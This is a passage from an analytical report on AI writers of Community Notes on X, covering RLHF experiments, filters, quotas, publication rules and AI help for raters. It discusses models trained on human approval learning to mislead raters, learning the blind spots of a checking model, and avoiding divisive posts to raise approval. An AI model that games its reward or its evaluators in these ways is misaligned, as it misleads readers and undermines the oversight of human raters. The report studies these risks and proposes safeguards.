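They also kept the newer model but shortened the stories again. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So missing information alone doesn't explain the original result, which also depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

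Wen's team replied in the version of this critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that shortened inputs are common outside the richest labs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Critics object that the 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as standard practice.

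The critique is convincing about the reading task, so the 2024 numbers are a poor estimate of how much well-run training misleads people. However, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the Chatbot Arena version and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming results are also less affected, because the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues still accept the general risk, and say it has already appeared in products that companies trained on user feedback.

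That last point matters for Community Notes because ratings on X come from passing volunteers, which makes them more like user feedback than like ratings from trained, paid labellers. The missing stories matter too, because De and colleagues' vote predictor reads the post and the note but not the page the note links to. An RLCF reward model built the same way couldn't check whether a source supports the note, so it would have the same flaw as the faulty reward model in the 2024 experiment. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest giving the reward model the evidence as well as the text.

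### How accurate are published notes?

The best evidence in favour of the raters comes from medicine. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by Matthew Allen and others, which found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Laprevotte, who gives the figure as 98%, adds that medical professionals judged the notes and that early Birdwatch notes mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. An error rate of about 3% is close to the starting point in the worked example.

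A broader check of health notes was less favourable. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked 634 notes that had reached Helpful status, first for whether the evidence was relevant to the post and then for whether the note represented its sources faithfully. They tested only the notes that passed both checks for general helpfulness. About 73% passed all three tests. The relevance test removed 11.7% and the faithfulness test another 14.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

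The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Allen's team checked whether the notes were accurate, while Wu and colleagues checked whether they matched their sources. A true note with a badly chosen link would pass the medical review but fail the source check. Vaccine claims are also unusually well documented, and GPT-4.1 rather than a doctor judged the relevance and faithfulness of the 634 notes. Still, readers have reason to complain if a note's link doesn't support it, even if the note is true.

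Neither study covers AI writers. The JAMA paper appeared in May 2024, and Wu and colleagues' data end on 4 August 2025, about a month before X admitted the first AI writer. Both therefore measure how well raters judge notes by people, who hadn't been trained over thousands of rounds to win approval. The evidence on AI notes is less direct. In Li and Bakker's field study, critical raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but this result also depends on raters noticing errors, and the study's AI writer had no special training on ratings. Nobody appears to have published an expert review of the CN Grok notes that the public sees.

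### The pull towards one safe style

RLCF could also make notes worse without making them false, by making them bland, as Li and colleagues feared. Once the model learns a formula that few raters dislike, training does little to push it toward anything else. A sharper explanation might help readers more, but its expected i_n falls if it annoys one camp.

The effect could extend to which posts get notes. A reward based on i_n would count even an accurate note as a failure if the two camps could not agree on it, as with the vote-count rumour that DiResta describes. CN Grok can decline to write, so this training could teach it to avoid the most divisive rumours, which would raise its approval rate.

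Li and colleagues propose paying the writer for novelty as well as for its predicted score. A draft could earn extra reward for an unusual style, a different framing or a new line of research, and the writer could learn some of these from notes by people. In its simplest form, the reward would be:

reward = expected i_n + w × novelty

Here w sets how much novelty counts. If w is too small, the writer returns to its formula, and if it is too large, the writer produces notes that are odd just for the sake of novelty. The embeddings that researchers use to measure diversity could also measure novelty, but they would reward unusual falsehoods too. Li and colleagues don't test the idea. They also suggest adjusting the bridging algorithm so that the polish of AI notes doesn't outweigh the substance of human ones.

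Separate accuracy checks address the more serious problem. Wu and colleagues apply three tests in order, so a note can count as helpful only if it first passes the tests of relevance and faithfulness. Fu and colleagues use the same order to evaluate their health notes. In training, a draft that failed a test would receive no reward. This is safer than adding an accuracy score to a helpfulness score, which could let a persuasive enough style make up for a factual error.

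The check has to use information other than the raters' votes. X trained one of the Community Writer's filters, the Helpfulness Rejector, to predict Helpful status, so it may well approve the same persuasive errors as the raters. Checking the source can catch some of these errors. But if the same checking model supplies the reward for long enough, the writer may learn what that model misses. Developers can reduce this risk by changing the checker from time to time and keeping another one out of training.

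Experts could check a random sample of published notes against their sources and record which notes are wrong, as a test that the writer never trains against. By the usual statistical standards, about 300 notes from before a round of training and 300 from after it would be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 3.1% to 8.7%. Each sample would be less than a tenth of the Helpful notes the Community Writer produces in a month.

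People would argue over the choice of experts, since much of Community Notes' appeal is to people who distrust professional fact-checkers. X could invite reviewers with different politics and publish their verdicts note by note, so that others could challenge them. X could use the error rate the reviewers find to decide whether to keep a newly trained writer or go back to the previous one, so they wouldn't need the power to remove a note.

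## Filtering drafts before people vote

Experts can only review notes that reach the public, and few notes do. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of all notes on X had the status Needs More Ratings in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years. Models can write as many drafts as their operators will pay for, but each draft needs about ten ratings from volunteers before the public can see it. X and the operators of AI writers therefore filter posts and drafts before the vote.

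### How many ratings a note needs

The penalties in the bridging algorithm hold back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that they work as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its score:

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the mean residual. A residual is the rating a person gave minus the rating predicted from their generosity and viewpoint. If a rater at the political midpoint has a baseline of 0.2 and marks a note helpful, which counts as 1, the residual is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

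A note needs a helpfulness score of 0.40. Putting that into the formula and solving for k gives:

k ≥ 3.588 / (r̄ − 0.40)

| Mean residual r̄ | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

In the earlier example of the bridging algorithm, four raters with a baseline of 0.5 all gave a note 1, so their mean residual was 0.5. With the penalties, that note would score only 0.15, and it would take 36 such raters to publish it. (The formula treats the raters' numbers as fixed, although each hourly refit shifts them slightly.)

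A favourable rating can even push a note below the threshold. Suppose a note has 18 ratings with a mean residual of 0.6, which gives it a score of just over 0.400. A generous rater with a baseline of 0.8 then marks it helpful. The new rating's residual is only 0.2, so the score falls to 0.393.

The penalties stop a handful of lucky or coordinated votes from publishing a note, but they also hold back many notes that raters like. Laprevotte refitted the model and found 529,847 notes at Needs More Ratings that met all the main requirements except the score. About a third of them (178,783) had a mean residual above 0.40, so they only needed more ratings of the same quality, but those ratings seldom arrive. Among the notes in this group that were at least six months old, 44.3% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

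More ratings would not give every note a verdict. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes at Needs More Ratings in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings in principle but still had no verdict.

### What each published note costs raters

For AI and human notes separately, R Street divided the total ratings by the number of notes that reached Helpful status. AI notes took 304 ratings per Helpful note and human notes took 908. R Street concludes that AI writers use raters' time about three times as efficiently as human writers.

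That ratio combines two differences. AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often, partly because AI writers worked on more promising posts. Human notes also received more ratings each, about 81 compared with 55. The extra ratings aren't necessarily wasted, because a note can keep receiving them after it appears, and they help confirm or reverse its status.

People could also give more ratings. R Street counted 1.4 million enrolled participants and 33.6 million ratings over about seven months, or roughly 24 per participant. It suggests rewarding accurate raters with badges, early access to new features or free X subscriptions, but warns that valuable rewards would also attract people who game the system. Other ways to reduce the need for human ratings, such as reusing approved notes and letting models vote, have their own problems.

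Without filters, AI writers could easily use up the available ratings. X's Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in four weeks of June 2026. Rating each draft ten times would have taken 2.4 million ratings, about half the number volunteers gave to all notes in a typical four weeks of R Street's data.

### Admission, quota and feeds

X controls whether each AI writer, including its own, can submit notes, how many it can submit and which posts it can choose from.

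To pass the admission test, a candidate needs working links in at least 95% of its 50 most recent practice notes, and a classifier must rate at least 98% of them free of abuse. X's ClaimOpinion model also compares the notes with past notes that reached Helpful status. At least 30% of the candidate's notes must score above the bottom fifth of those past notes, and no more than 30% can fall in the bottom twentieth.

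This is a low threshold, because about 80% of a candidate's notes would score above the bottom fifth if they were as good as past Helpful notes, and the test requires only 30%. The test also checks that a link works, but not that the linked page supports the note. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed on ClaimOpinion scores. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never published a note for raters, and 32 passed and published notes for raters.

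The quota is stricter because it depends on how raters respond. X calculates a hit rate for each AI writer:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all notes

X calculates the hit rate in two ways and uses the higher result. One covers the last 100 notes. The other covers the last 14 days and leaves out notes that have neither a verdict nor ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts few people see. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. Human authors average 1.4% by the same measure, which would allow an AI writer only the minimum of five notes a day.

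New writers start with a limit of ten notes a day, and nobody can submit more than five times their recent daily average. If three of a writer's last five verdicts are Not Helpful, the limit drops to five notes a day. If eight of the last ten are Not Helpful, it drops to two.

The formula also rewards operators for deleting bad notes early. A deleted note still counts in the total, but it never counts as Not Helpful if it was deleted before its verdict. For example, a writer with 100 notes, of which 15 are Helpful and 5 are Not Helpful, has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. If its operator had deleted those five notes before raters rejected them, its hit rate would be 15% and its limit would be 200 notes a day.

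The third control is the choice of posts. X sorts them into four feeds, according to how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note:

| Feed | Signal required from users | Posts per day | Median age of a post | Share of posts with Helpful human notes that the feed contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several note requests, with the strongest overall signal | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
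| Large | Several note requests | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | One note request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as asking Grok whether the post is true | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

X gives more weight to requests from users whose earlier requests led to Helpful notes. A post usually enters the XXL feed first and moves to the smaller feeds as requests accumulate. Posts in the Small feed are therefore the best prospects for notes, but also the oldest.

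Every AI writer starts with the Small feed. To use the Large and XL feeds, it must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of its notes rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days. A writer with a hit rate of 5% can't meet that condition, because writing 15 notes a day for 90 days would give it a surplus of at most about 68. A writer with a hit rate of 10% could reach 100 in as little as 20 days.

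In June 2026, AI writers other than X's own wrote 64% of their notes on posts from the Small feed and 31% on posts from the Large feed. The typical post in either feed was about ten hours old.

### The Community Writer's own filters

The Community Writer adds several more filters before and after it submits a note. The first, the Notable Post Model, is a small neural network that predicts whether a post will receive a Helpful note from anyone. It uses the post's text, age, views, replies and reposts, and facts about the author, such as follower count, whether the account is a known parody, and how earlier notes on the author's posts turned out.

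The program doesn't use this filter on the Small feed, where users have already shown strong demand. On the XXL feed, the filter removes 83% of posts and reduces the feed's coverage of posts with Helpful human notes from 73.4% to 55.8%. The program therefore skips about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people wrote a Helpful note.

The filter removes some posts only because they are too obscure to get ten ratings, no matter how false they are. Skipping them saves raters' time, but it also directs AI notes towards posts by people with large followings.

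CN Grok and Grok 4.20 then research each remaining post. Unless they decline to write, the program takes up to three drafts from each and uses ClaimOpinion to pick each model's best. Those drafts go to the rejectors, models that look for reasons to discard them.

The Helpfulness Rejector predicts whether raters will approve a note. The program runs it five times per draft and sets a stricter standard for posts from the larger feeds. The Recent Context Rejector compares a draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that raters rejected or the program deleted, to keep the program from repeating mistakes. These notes all come from the Community Writer's own submissions, because X releases data on other authors' notes only after 48 hours.

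The Screenshot Rejector checks evidence for posts with pictures or video. It compares images of the post with images of the pages the note cites. If a note says that a video comes from an earlier event, the cited page must show the same video. A draft that fails must then pass three more checks. The Screenshot Rejector tests a note's evidence much more directly than the Helpfulness Rejector, which can also look up sources but which X trained to predict approval.

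Filtering continues after a note is submitted. Every 60 seconds, the Deletion Model checks the ratings on each note and predicts whether it will reach Helpful status. The model uses the number of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings and the reasons raters gave, with separate counts for raters on each side and near the midpoint. The program can delete a note after three or four ratings if the prediction is very confident, and applies its ordinary threshold from the fifth rating onwards. Contributors no longer see deleted notes.

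If a note passes the filters but still isn't rated Helpful, the program checks whether to revise it after one hour and again after three. Another rejector discards revisions that don't differ meaningfully from the previous version, so raters don't have to judge nearly the same text twice.

### From 240,000 drafts to 3,600 Helpful notes

Miller and colleagues counted how many posts passed each stage between 2 and 29 June 2026:

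| Source of the post | Posts after the Notable Post Model | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large feed | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL feed | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revisions | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
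| Total | | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 |

The totals can count the same post more than once, because the program sometimes returns to a post. About one draft in six reached raters, and one submission in eleven became Helpful. The filters were strictest where users had given the weakest signals. The program submitted 28% of its drafts from the Small feed but only 12% of those from the XXL feed. As a result, the same share of submissions from each feed, 10.5%, became Helpful.

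The Community Writer produced 52% of all Helpful notes in those four weeks, and its notes received 22% of all ratings. It therefore took about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as other authors did.

Miller and colleagues built and run the program, and chose this measure of its success. The comparison group also includes many inexperienced human authors. The gap was smaller when they compared the Community Writer with top writers: 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for top writers. Some of this advantage comes from deletion, which stops a failing note from collecting more ratings. When Miller and colleagues applied their Deletion Model to every author's past notes and counted only notes with enough ratings for a verdict, the Community Writer still had the highest success rate, but its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically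 significant.

Filtering drafts for approval does save effort, but like training on approval, it can lead the program to avoid divisive posts. If notes on disputed election rumours keep failing, the Notable Post Model may predict that the next one will fail too.

### Who decides what raters see

X's main argument that people remain in charge is that they vote on the notes. In June, raters approved notes on only 9% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted one, so they were not simply approving whatever it sent them. Keith Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them. People also influence the filters, because their requests fill the feeds and their past ratings train the models that select posts and drafts. A human author can still write a note on any post the program skips.

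However, a veto gives people less control when software selects what comes up for a vote. Raters never saw about 200,000 of the Community Writer's drafts in June. The filters also use past votes to predict what raters want, and raters can't correct a wrong prediction about a note they never see. The Notable Post Model learns from Helpful notes by any author, so people can partly correct later versions by writing successful notes on the kind of post it rejects. The Recent Context Rejector lacks this check because it uses only notes that the Community Writer submitted.

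Early deletion is harder to defend than filtering, because it interrupts a vote that has already begun. A note normally needs at least five ratings to receive Not Helpful status, but the program can remove it after three. If the first three raters dislike a note, with residuals of −0.5, and everyone after them likes it, with residuals of 0.8, the note would reach Helpful status with its 19th rating by the formula above. This is probably rare, and human authors can delete their own notes too. But Miller and colleagues' tests show that the Deletion Model becomes more accurate as ratings accumulate, so it has the least evidence when it deletes earliest.

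People therefore decide which notes the public sees, but software makes most of the decisions about which AI notes people consider. Whether this matters depends on how many good notes the filters discard, and Miller and colleagues don't report that number for the rejectors.

X could find out by sending raters a random 1% of the drafts that the rejectors discard. In June, that would have meant about 2,000 notes and perhaps 20,000 ratings, less than half a percent of a normal month's total. If raters approved these drafts nearly as often as the ones the program submitted, the rejectors would be discarding good notes for little benefit. X could also leave up a random sample of the notes that the Deletion Model would remove and see how many recover.

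### Six accounts run by X

The filters matter more because X now runs most of the AI writing. In late 2025, an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight official AI writers produced between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. DiResta reports that by September 2026, six accounts that use the Community Writer had written more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes. Outsiders did not learn that X operated these accounts until the company published its paper and code that autumn.

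X's main safeguard is that its program follows the same admission, quota and voting rules as everyone else's. The program runs outside X's internal systems and uses only the public interface. X has also published the program's code, the prompts for its writers and rejectors, and a list of the accounts it uses, so outsiders can inspect how it selects posts and copy most of the design.

These safeguards prevent X from simply publishing its own notes, but they don't give other operators the same resources. X's engineers can use Grok and search the platform for free, while outsiders have to pay for both, and few volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. DiResta, who runs an election bot, describes these payments in her account of building it as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

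The quota also limits large operators less than it appears to. It allows each account at most 500 notes a day, but the Community Writer averaged about 1,430 a day in June by using several accounts. Miller and colleagues say these let them test new features and models without disrupting the main system, and other operators may run several accounts too. But each account must be admitted separately, and another 500 notes a day is of much use only to an operator with a great many drafts.

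Only writers successful enough to qualify for the XXL feed can see ratings in real time, which the Deletion Model requires. These writers also reach posts earlier. When the Community Writer and another AI writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer proposed its note first 95% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

X's large share comes mostly from submitting more notes and submitting them sooner. Better notes don't seem to explain it. DiResta found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts reach Helpful status once deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human authors.

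X could reduce the imbalance by applying the daily limit to each operator instead of each account. A limit of 500 would have cut the Community Writer's June submissions by about 65%. If its success rate had stayed the same, the public would have seen about 2,400 fewer Helpful notes. The actual loss might be smaller, because the program could submit only its most promising drafts and other authors could cover some of the posts. Giving outside operators free or cheap access to X's search would also reduce the imbalance, without removing any notes, but X would have to pay for it.

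R Street proposes making better use of ratings by sending raters first to notes from writers with the best records, which would make the concentration worse. X already does some of this by giving top writers priority in the notifications it sends to raters. Doing more of it would probably get more notes published in the short term, but new writers would find it harder to collect the ratings they need to establish a record.

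### Changing the publication rule

Platforms could also get more from the ratings they already have by changing the criteria for publishing a note. Since late 2025, for example, X has run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has assessed them.

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed going further with a rule based on precedent. The rule would publish a note if its ratings are stronger than those that were enough to publish earlier notes. The notes can be on different subjects, so a note about a football match can serve as a precedent for one about vaccines.

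The rule uses four numbers from each of the two political camps: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the midpoint. Support measures how far ratings exceed what each rater usually gives, and opposition measures how far they fall below it. A cap limits how much any single rating can count.

One note beats another only if it does at least as well on all eight numbers. Suppose X published an earlier note with support of 2.0 on the left and 1.5 on the right, and opposition of 0.3 and 0.4 in the same order. A new note has support of 2.2 and 1.8, and opposition of 0.2 and 0.4. If it also has enough ratings from each camp, it beats the earlier note. If its opposition on the right were 0.5, it would not beat the earlier note, however much support it had on the left.

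The rule publishes a note that meets four conditions:

1. It beats at least five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that raters rejected in the past beats it.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, which takes about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still meet the other conditions if one more rater from either camp opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so a rating above the rater's usual level can never cause a note to be excluded. In the earlier example, the generous rater's vote would have helped the note.

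Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes that people and AI writers had created between November 2025 and August 2026, using older notes as precedents. The test replayed the ratings in the order they arrived. To compare quality, Laprevotte used ratings from users whom X had asked at random, which the rule itself did not use. The last column gives the share of their helpful and not helpful ratings that were helpful:

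| Notes published by | Number of notes | Helpful share among randomly chosen raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| The precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

If X used the rule alongside its current system, it would publish 39.2% more notes. When both systems published a note, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster. The mean lead was longer, at 9.3 hours, because X's system is very slow to publish some notes.

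This result is promising because the additional notes would require no extra ratings. But the new notes had a lower helpful share than X's published notes as a whole, which scored 90.8%. X's main model had also firmly rejected more than a third of the new notes, and R Street describes that flag as a sign of political polarisation. Even so, few raters opposed the new notes. Their median share of not helpful ratings was 6.4%, compared with 6.7% for all of X's published notes and 15.0% for the notes that only X published.

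Some of the early decisions also looked wrong later. Of the additional notes published before their status would have locked, 34.1% no longer met the rule's conditions after two weeks. X could keep checking these notes and withdraw the ones that fail, which would leave 22,351 additional notes with a helpful share of 91.0%, about the same as X's own. Readers would still have seen the withdrawn notes for a while, so X would have to decide how many temporary mistakes to accept in return for faster notes.

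The rule makes it harder to block a good note but easier to promote a bad one. In simulations, one established account could suppress 24.4% of published notes under X's main model but only 5.6% with the rule added. With the rule, five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes published, compared with 4.0% under X's model alone. Laprevotte also tested a stricter version, in which a note must still pass after losing one strong supporting rating. That lowered the 17.7% to 11.9%, but it reduced the number of additional notes to 19,927 and the median time saved to about ten minutes.

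A replay can't show how people would have rated a note if it had appeared earlier, or whether the extra notes were accurate. It's also unclear whether the rule is the best way to publish more notes. The rule chose better notes than a version of X's main model with a lower threshold. But when Laprevotte relaxed a reconstruction of the Gaussian scorer instead, the notes that only the scorer added did slightly better than those that only the precedent rule added. These reconstructions only approximate X's system, so X would need to test both options with its own code.

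Neither option helps much with notes that raters never find. The notes that only the precedent rule published had a median of 50 ratings, while more than half of the notes stuck at Needs More Ratings have fewer than ten.

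## Helping raters check a note

A better publication rule makes better use of existing ratings, and AI could also help people give better ones. To judge a note properly, raters have to open the link, find the relevant passage, compare it with the note and the post, and consider what the author left out. This is a lot of work for volunteers, and many seem to skip it. About a quarter of the Helpful notes that Wu and colleagues checked cited irrelevant evidence or did not represent their sources faithfully.

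Rater assistance can do some of this checking before the vote. The options differ in how much they decide for the rater:

| Help | What the rater sees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the source | The passage the note relies on, quoted word for word | The passage is real but beside the point, or the model leaves out one that contradicts it |
| Listing flaws | Objections to the note's facts, sources or logic | The model invents flaws, or finds none and the rater takes that as approval |
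| Staging a debate | One model's case for the note and another's case against it | The more skilful case wins, or a settled question looks open |
| Giving a verdict | A judgement such as "accurate", perhaps with reasons and a confidence score | The rater copies the model's mistakes |
| Casting the vote | Nothing, because the model rates the note | Nobody is left to notice a mistake |

An older analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, pooled many experiments in which people worked with AI. Together, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but better at creating things. Rating a note is a decision, so this suggests AI is less likely to help raters than writers. The newer experiments mostly used paid raters and other kinds of fact-checking, so they can only suggest what would happen on X.

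### Showing the source

Google DeepMind ran one of the most detailed comparisons, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Paid raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

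The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

The researchers then tested whether an assistant could help people on sentences where it was less accurate than they were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output.

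Of the selections tested, only search results plus quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. The quotations helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to come from picking out the relevant passage.

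The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, raters without help were 82.7% accurate across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Many active raters on X have given hundreds of ratings, so they may be more like the practised group. If so, source checks would help newcomers most.

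Jain and colleagues got their best result by using the AI's answer when it was confident and the human majority's answer when it was not. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. Practice may also explain some of this two-point gain, because the votes with quotations came later and from a pool that included people who had already taken part.

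Software can confirm that a quotation in a Community Note appears on the linked page, so a model can't make one up. But a genuine passage can still mislead. The Los Angeles rumour about Spencer Pratt claimed that he had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes how X's Collaborative Note tool drafted a note that cited NBC News and Wikipedia to confirm the count. The tool had correctly established that the screenshot was real but had not checked the claim about the votes. The screenshot showed a one-minute delay in a data feed.

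A rater who saw only the passage behind that note might well have approved it. So the assistant needs to search beyond the note's link, as DeepMind's did, and also show the best evidence against the note.

### Listing the flaws

A critic goes further than a quotation by pointing out possible flaws to the rater. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Critics that report more real flaws also tend to report more that don't exist.

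Invented flaws are a particular problem for volunteers, because checking one can take as long as checking the note itself. Requiring the AI to back its challenges with quotations, as the ICLR critic must, would help. A rater can quickly check a challenge like "the linked page gives this figure for 2019, not 2024", but can do little with "the note lacks context".

A short list can also reassure raters too much. If the critic reports no problems, the note may be sound, or the critic may have failed to open the page. A useful critic would list what it checked as well as what it found.

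Writers can use AI criticism more easily than raters can. A writer can address a small objection by changing a sentence, but a rater can only choose between three answers and may reject a good note over a minor flaw. In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters the AI's reasoning as well as the quotations did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. An AI critic for raters should probably raise only serious problems that it can document.

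### Two models argue over the note

Li and colleagues proposed a debate because a critic presents only one side. One model attacks the note by looking for misrepresented sources, counter-evidence and gaps in logic. Another defends it, and the rater decides which is right. The idea comes from AI safety researchers, who hope that a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one.

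Earlier experiments gave this hope some support. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped people judge answers when the debaters had information the judges lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. A rater who hasn't read the source is in a similar position to those judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test for Community Notes, where raters often have strong opinions before they start. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They first recorded their judgement and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly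 chosen side, and could ask questions before giving a final answer.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all participants | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, all participants | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

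Each protocol covered 448 sessions. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics, which is encouraging for a system that needs agreement between people with different views. Its advantage over the single adviser was large for the mainstream group but not statistically significant for sceptics. Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right.

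The single adviser is a weak baseline because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and any reasonable assistant would do better. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is therefore a better guide to the value of debate than the ten-point gap between the protocols.

DeepMind's raters also saw a debate, but they were about as accurate as raters without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. That debate was only a single exchange, with two opposing explanations on one screen, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it. Rahman and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could question the debaters and spent about 11 minutes on each claim, about seven times the minute and a half R Street allows for rating a note.

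Debates long enough to help would therefore take too much of raters' time if every note had one. X could reserve debates for notes with wide reach and conflicting ratings. Even then, a debate about facts can't settle whether a joke needed a note.

### Giving a verdict

The quickest way to help raters is to show them a model's verdict on whether the note is right. This works well when the model is right but badly when it is wrong, because of over-reliance, which means following an AI's wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right.

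On the difficult sentences, DeepMind's raters were right 86% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct and came with quotations and reasoning, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and the help brought no clear gain overall. Raters clearly over-relied on the AI when its verdict came with reasons or a confidence score, but not when they saw the verdict alone.

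So explanations don't reliably protect against a model's mistakes. Si and colleagues warned of this in a 2024 paper, concluding in its title that language models help people verify facts "except when they are convincingly wrong". The single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was an extreme case. In 140 sessions, the participant began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The participant ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions.

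An AI verdict may not even save raters time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected over 7,000 labels from 410 people on subjective tasks that could have several reasonable answers. People who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. Helpfulness is also partly subjective, so AI verdicts could change which notes are rated helpful and make raters more confident in their ratings.

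Breaking the verdict into steps doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people fact-checked claims with an AI that laid out its work in stages. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone, even though they put some effort into the intermediate steps and did not follow the AI blindly.

### Eleven raters and one assistant

Most of these experiments measure raters one at a time, but Community Notes depends on groups. A group can be more accurate than its members because they make different mistakes, but a shared assistant can take that advantage away by leading them to make the same ones.

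If eleven people judge a note independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, a majority will be right 92% of the time.

Now give all eleven the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time. Each rater follows it on 60% of occasions and otherwise judges alone. The chance that any one rater is right goes up:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

But the raters' mistakes now tend to coincide. When the assistant is right, each rater has an 88% chance of being right (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), and the majority is right 99.9% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, only people who ignore it can be right. Each rater's chance falls to 28% (0.4 × 0.7), and the majority is right only 5.8% of the time. Putting the two cases together gives:

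0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 0.81

Each rater has gained six percentage points, but the majority has lost eleven. If a study scored only individual raters, its results would support using this assistant. Real raters make some of the same mistakes even without AI, so their majority would probably start below 92% and have less room to fall.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same problem in real groups. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, ranging from fact-checking to spotting deception by AI systems. Groups of three answered each question without help, with a choice of three AI answers, or with an AI that split the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers.

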